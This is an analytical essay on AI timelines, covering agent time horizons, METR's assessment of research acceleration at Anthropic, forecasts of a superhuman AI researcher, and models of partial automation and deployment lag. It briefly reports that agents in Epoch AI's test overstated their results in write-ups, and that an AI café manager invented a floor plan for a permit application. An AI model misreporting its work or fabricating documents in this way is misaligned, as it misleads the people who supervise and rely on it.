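In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, author and investor Naam (2026) compared both companies' data with popular forecasts. Naam estimated METR horizons for the companies' models from their scores on a general index of AI capability. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The trend in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, was more than 110 times too high for either company. According to Faisal, Naam put the internal horizons at about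 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

These ratios probably exaggerate how much weaker agents are in practice. Naam discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of them were, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which in Ord's model would cut its 80% horizon nearly in half. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Company employees also get more done in an hour than METR's contractors could, because they already know the project. Anthropic's agents may be ahead, but the company has published less data of this kind.

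Even if these objections accounted for a tenfold difference, a three- or fourfold gap would remain. Redwood Research had guessed early in 2026 that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The reliability problem also looks worse on real work. If OpenAI's internal horizons are about two and a half hours at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about 0.1, well below GPT-5's 0.18 on METR's tests.

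More work by agents doesn't necessarily bring a matching increase in research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, summarises OpenAI charts showing that researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900% since July. The amount of code each contributor changed had followed a similar trend, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Experiments need computing time and someone to decide which are worth running, so either could have become the new limit.

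Other evidence suggests a larger effect. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusual access examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from it that Anthropic's progress was already at least twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the claim is compatible with OpenAI's and Google's data on supervision, because agents can double a team's output while every member of the team is still directing them.

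In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents could do a whole piece of research themselves. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let each spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

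The first two models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. A supervisor would have had to go through the experiments to avoid accepting failed research as a success. A failed software test takes seconds to read, but checking a research claim can take a skilled person days, so the agent saves much less labour.

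## What does the record imply for AI timelines?

Self-driving cars reached the public in large numbers years later than many company leaders had forecast, and some forecasters expect AI agents to be late for similar reasons. Others expect AI to take over AI research as early as 2027. The two groups differ partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they are forecasting different things. An AI system that can do a job might arrive years before one that employers trust to do it alone, and it might take years more for AI to replace most of the people who now do that job.

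### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their account, set out in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, researchers first invent a method and companies build products with it. People then start using the products, and organisations change their procedures and rules to suit them. The early steps depend on lessons from the later ones. For example, Waymo had to test its software on real streets to find its flaws, whereas AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

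If most work resembles driving in this respect, each new generation of AI can come only after people have used the last one. For example, the medical software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep supervising AI, mainly because employers will find poorly controlled systems too error-prone to be worth using.

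People who expect faster change can reply that a flexible enough AI would adapt to a company without the company having to reorganise around it. They can also argue that firms that adopted it early could take customers from those that waited. This second argument is more convincing for software companies than for metros, which face little competition.

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, made a different case. His median forecast for the automation of all remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of ten years or less. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. NVIDIA's annual revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. But he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation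 it doubled at most twice in the next 25 years.

The AI industry has since grown faster than Erdil's argument would suggest. In July 2026, the podcast host Wiblin put its revenue at more than $50 billion a year (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was growing at an eightfold annual rate. Growing from $50 billion to $20 trillion, a 400-fold increase, would take less than three years at the two companies' recent pace, or five and a half years if revenue only tripled each year. Erdil argued that such growth doesn't last, so neither figure is a forecast.

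Another of his observations has held up less well. He noted that AI companies earned no more per chip than when ChatGPT came out, despite much better models. Wiblin reported that the price of renting the same chip had risen by 50% since December 2025, even though newer chips were available. The most likely explanation is that customers were getting more value from the AI running on the older chips.

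The journalist Timothy Lee draws most directly on the history of vehicles. *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025) compared the mood in the AI industry with that of the self-driving industry in 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. In a later debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discussed when AI and robots could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median was 50 years.

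Lee pointed out that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a physical job and hire a person for the rest, because a simple robot with a human helper will be cheaper than a robot that can do everything. Cotra replied that robots mainly lack good enough software, and that AI developers would have a strong financial reason to train them on the remaining tasks, at least in chip production. They disagree mostly about physical work, so Lee could be right about mines and factories even if AI soon takes over work done on computers.

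### Karpathy's change of mind

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take about a decade to work properly. When his interviewer asked about the bottlenecks, he answered "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). Two months later he tried new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

According to Wiblin, models became less likely to fail at each step of a long task, until programmers found it quicker to delegate a well-defined task than to do it themselves. This happened even though nobody had removed the obstacles that sceptics were discussing that autumn, such as the inability of models to keep learning after training. A steady fall in the failure rate can therefore suddenly change how people work once the rate is low enough for delegating to save time.

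Karpathy's reversal still concerned partial automation. He described programmers writing less and less of the code, not companies that no longer needed programmers. His October forecast could turn out too pessimistic about partial automation but roughly right about full autonomy.

### How much should a lost bet change a forecast?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, bet in 2016 that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets at even odds and gave himself a 60% chance of winning. By the deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified.

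The dozen lost bets were all on the same event, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If you had thought it equally likely that Christiano's 60% forecasts came true 60% of the time or only 30% of the time, one failure would raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 64%, a modest change. Christiano concluded that he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

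His experience also suggests that, contrary to the popular story, not everyone was too optimistic about self-driving cars. Most of the people he talked to in 2016 thought he was too confident, including the three who worked on the technology. The famous failed forecasts came largely from executives with cars or shares to sell, so they may be weak evidence of what most experts believed.

In 2023 Christiano also forecast that self-driving taxis would reach ten of the 50 largest US cities in about two and a half years, or around the start of 2026. Waymo alone was in 11 cities before its September 2026 expansion. Some of those may not be among the 50 largest, but the forecast was at least close.

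He drew only a limited lesson for AI, because driving depends unusually heavily on constant vigilance, while programmers can test and correct their work. He gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that by November 2026 he expected very rapid progress much sooner and warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The new evidence about AI changed his views much more than losing the bets had.

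### What METR found at Anthropic

Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026 because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

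METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

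The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

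Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives roughly the same result. If the true overall figure were 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same share would give only about 1.3, the top of the range that AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

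Outsiders cannot settle the question from the public report, because Anthropic redacted details that it said could help competitors. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled it either, since METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term roughly means AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

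They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in models' ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
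| Extend the growing effect of each gain in capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods agree fairly well, but most of them depend on recent data from Anthropic, so several would be wrong together if the company's acceleration were temporary or METR had overestimated it. The full model also allows automation to speed up later research, which is one reason its date is earlier. When Lifland and colleagues conditioned the model on a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, its forecast moved later.

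AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts repeatedly. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even their most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they would infer from METR's report three months later.

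It is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but such large swings in a year suggest that the uncertainty is wider than any single update implies. Until recently, events also appeared to be moving more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. But they and their colleagues now think the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Weaker models may speed up research more than the forecasters expected, or METR's estimate may be too high.

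Mowshowitz, a commentator who also expects rapid progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown.

Sceptics can point out that METR measured faster improvement at well-specified tasks, which doesn't show that models are improving as quickly at choosing what to study. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models still fell short on open-ended tasks. Wiblin described a café in Stockholm where an AI manager hired staff and arranged the electricity supply, but also invented a floor plan for a permit application. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many new cafés lose money under human managers too, so the errors are better evidence of the AI's limits than the loss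 is.

Supporters of short timelines reply that sceptics have named one obstacle after another and that models have kept improving anyway. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that it observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic withheld the analysis behind that conclusion.

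### What if people still do the last 5%?

Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and AI can do 95 of them almost instantly. The other five hours still need a person, so the project can go at most 20 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the original work in no time, the greatest possible speed-up is

1 / (1 − a)

| Share automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
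| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human work |

Most of the effect of automation comes when it is nearly complete. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might transform the economy, therefore separately forecasts the time between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. In his model, developers cross this gap by adding computing power and improving their software, and partial automation helps them do both faster. On the old lines of the Paris metro, decades passed between automatic driving and driverless trains, which is a reason to expect a long gap.

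The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They compare tasks to links in a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI makes some tasks almost free, the remaining tasks limit total output, and people spend more of their time and money on them.

Computing power for experiments may limit how much automation can speed up AI research. Suppose researchers spend half of a project's time thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments. Making the thinking and programming ten times as fast would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and making them instantaneous would only double its speed.

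Cotra used a more forgiving model to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from both more computing power and better software. If each normally contributes half, software has to improve three times as fast to double overall progress while computing power grows at its usual rate. She assumed a range of two to three times.

Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumed that the two were equally important and more of one could partly make up for less of the other. Under those assumptions, software progress rises with the square root of research labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised her estimate of the labour needed to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally reported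 a 12-fold speed-up, although people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

If Cotra is right, experiments must limit research less than in the example above, where even instantaneous thinking only doubled the speed. A tenfold speed-up would also mean that people were doing at most 10% of the work they used to do on each project. But her result depends on METR's estimate and on how easily labour can replace experiments, which nobody has measured well.

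An AI researcher told Wiblin that some PhD work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks partly to shared software. Yet the field had progressed at a roughly constant rate because the remaining problems had become harder. If that continues, AI could make researchers far more productive without speeding up progress much.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use another kind of model, the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In this model, the quality of the result depends on the product of the quality of every task. If a job has ten steps and a person completes each correctly 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time. Handing one step to a machine that is right half the time cuts this to about 46%, however cheap the machine is.

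Gans and Goldfarb add that when automation takes over some of a person's tasks, that person can concentrate on the rest and do them better. The remaining human work can then become more valuable, and the machine that eventually replaces it has to match a person who does only that work. Employers may also find it worthwhile to automate several tasks together when automating any one alone would not pay, much as AT&T did with switching and billing.

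### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The share of tasks that AI does is a poor guide to whether it could work alone. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra instead asks what would happen to output if all the people disappeared.

**Adequacy** is the point at which machines could produce at least some output without people. Farm machinery has not reached it, because without farmers the tractors would sit idle and output would fall to zero. At **parity**, removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. At **supremacy**, removing the people would increase output, as it does in chess, where a human partner can only slow the computer down.

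In the earlier example, AI does 95% of the hours of work, but the project can't finish until people do the other 5%. The project may go nearly 20 times as fast, but the AI still falls short of adequacy, as does the automation in airliners.

Cotra thought AI was very close to adequacy at AI research, meaning that AI agents could just barely keep the research going on their own. She thought AI might already have reached that point, but expected it within the next couple of years. She guessed that parity would follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, because AI would by then be speeding up its own development. People may not notice when AI reaches adequacy, since no company would hand over its research to such agents.

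Her parity milestone is close to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher. Both compare a company with AI and no human researchers to one with human researchers and no AI. So Lifland and colleagues could be right about 2027 even if people were still useful in AI research, as pilots are in aircraft that mostly fly themselves.

### Splitting a forecast into three parts

The history of automation is most useful if you split a forecast into three parts: when a system can do the job's tasks, how much longer it takes to become reliable enough to work alone, and how long it then takes to spread (the deployment lag).

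If we date basic capability to Karpathy's faultless ride, self-driving cars took about six more years to become reliable enough for Waymo's driverless service. Waymo has been expanding for another six years, and its cars are still only a tiny share of American vehicles. Someone extrapolating the trend in demonstration rides would have missed both delays.

The length of each part varies greatly. Chess players could switch programs at once, but lift attendants took decades to disappear. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and about a century passed before engineers made engines suitable for ships and locomotives. That delay came mainly from the need to improve the engine, so counting it all as deployment would exaggerate how slowly people adopt a machine that works.

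Suppose that in January 2028 agents can complete 90% of the tasks in three jobs, and that each further nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes 15 months. The 15-month figure is close to the pace implied by GPT-5's results and the recent growth in time horizons. The required success rates and deployment lags in the table are also assumptions, chosen to illustrate the calculation.

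| Illustrative assumptions | AI research in a laboratory | Routine office work, such as processing invoices | A licensed profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic capability | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Success rate needed to work alone | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Time to reach it | None | 15 months | 30 months |
| Deployment lag | 6 months | 3 years | 10 years |
| **Widespread work without supervision** | **July 2028** | **April 2032** | **July 2040** |

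The three dates span 12 years, although the agents become capable of all three jobs in the same month. The laboratory can accept a lower success rate because its agents can test many ideas and discard the failures. The office has to connect its systems and reorganise its work. The profession may need new laws, insurance and evidence from years of supervised use.

If each nine took 30 months, as it may have for Tesla's software, the office date would move to July 2033 and the professional date to January 2043. If each nine took seven and a half months, half the baseline, the professional date would come forward only to April 2039. Shortening the deployment lag from ten years to five would bring the professional date forward four times as much.

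Adding the three parts can also make the total too long, because they can overlap. A company can prepare its systems and seek approval while the agents are still improving, just as Waymo tested in new cities while its cars were carrying passengers elsewhere. But if partial automation provides most of the benefit, an employer may never remove the last person. A forecast should therefore include some probability that full automation never happens, as well as a range of dates.

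The historical record is much less useful for the first part. Delays to metro conversions don't help predict when a language model will be able to design an experiment, and METR's findings at Anthropic are far more relevant to that. The record is a reason to doubt anyone who predicts when AI will be able to do a job and assumes the workers will leave then.

### Is an AI laboratory more like a mine or a public road?

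An AI company controls much of its research as closely as a mining company controls its site. It owns the code and computers, can rewrite its tools to suit agents, and can run experiments without affecting the public. It needs few permissions to let agents do the work, and it has a strong incentive to do so because a small lead can be worth billions of dollars. For these reasons, the laboratory in the table has a short deployment lag.

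Erdil would object that a researcher's job is messier than it looks from outside. In his 2025 article for Epoch AI, he argued that automating AI research would not be much easier than automating remote work in general. A haul truck repeats a known trip, and anyone can see when it has stopped. A research agent has to choose what to investigate, and its report may be convincing even when the experiment failed. Even if the company controls the computers the agent works on, the agent will still face unfamiliar problems, because research exists to find them.

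Programming and running experiments are therefore like driving in a mine, while choosing a direction and judging results are more like driving on a public road. If the company automates only the first two tasks, its researchers can become much more productive and still be needed, just as mines with driverless trucks still need many people.

A laboratory also doesn't control how other institutions use its models. Even if no person had helped to design a new model, hospitals, banks and governments would still have to decide what to let it do. Faster research could produce a better model by next year, but these institutions would still lack ten years of evidence about how it behaves.

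The mine is a poor guide, however, because driverless trucks never helped engineers design better trucks, whereas AI that automates AI research could speed up its own improvement. If progress continues to accelerate, each additional nine of reliability could take less time, and agents might help companies reorganise their work and prepare applications for approval. If limited computing power or harder problems hold research back, improvement could slow again before agents can do the remaining work. METR's estimate makes continued acceleration more likely than it seemed in the summer of 2026, but about a year of faster progress at one company is too little to rule out a slowdown.
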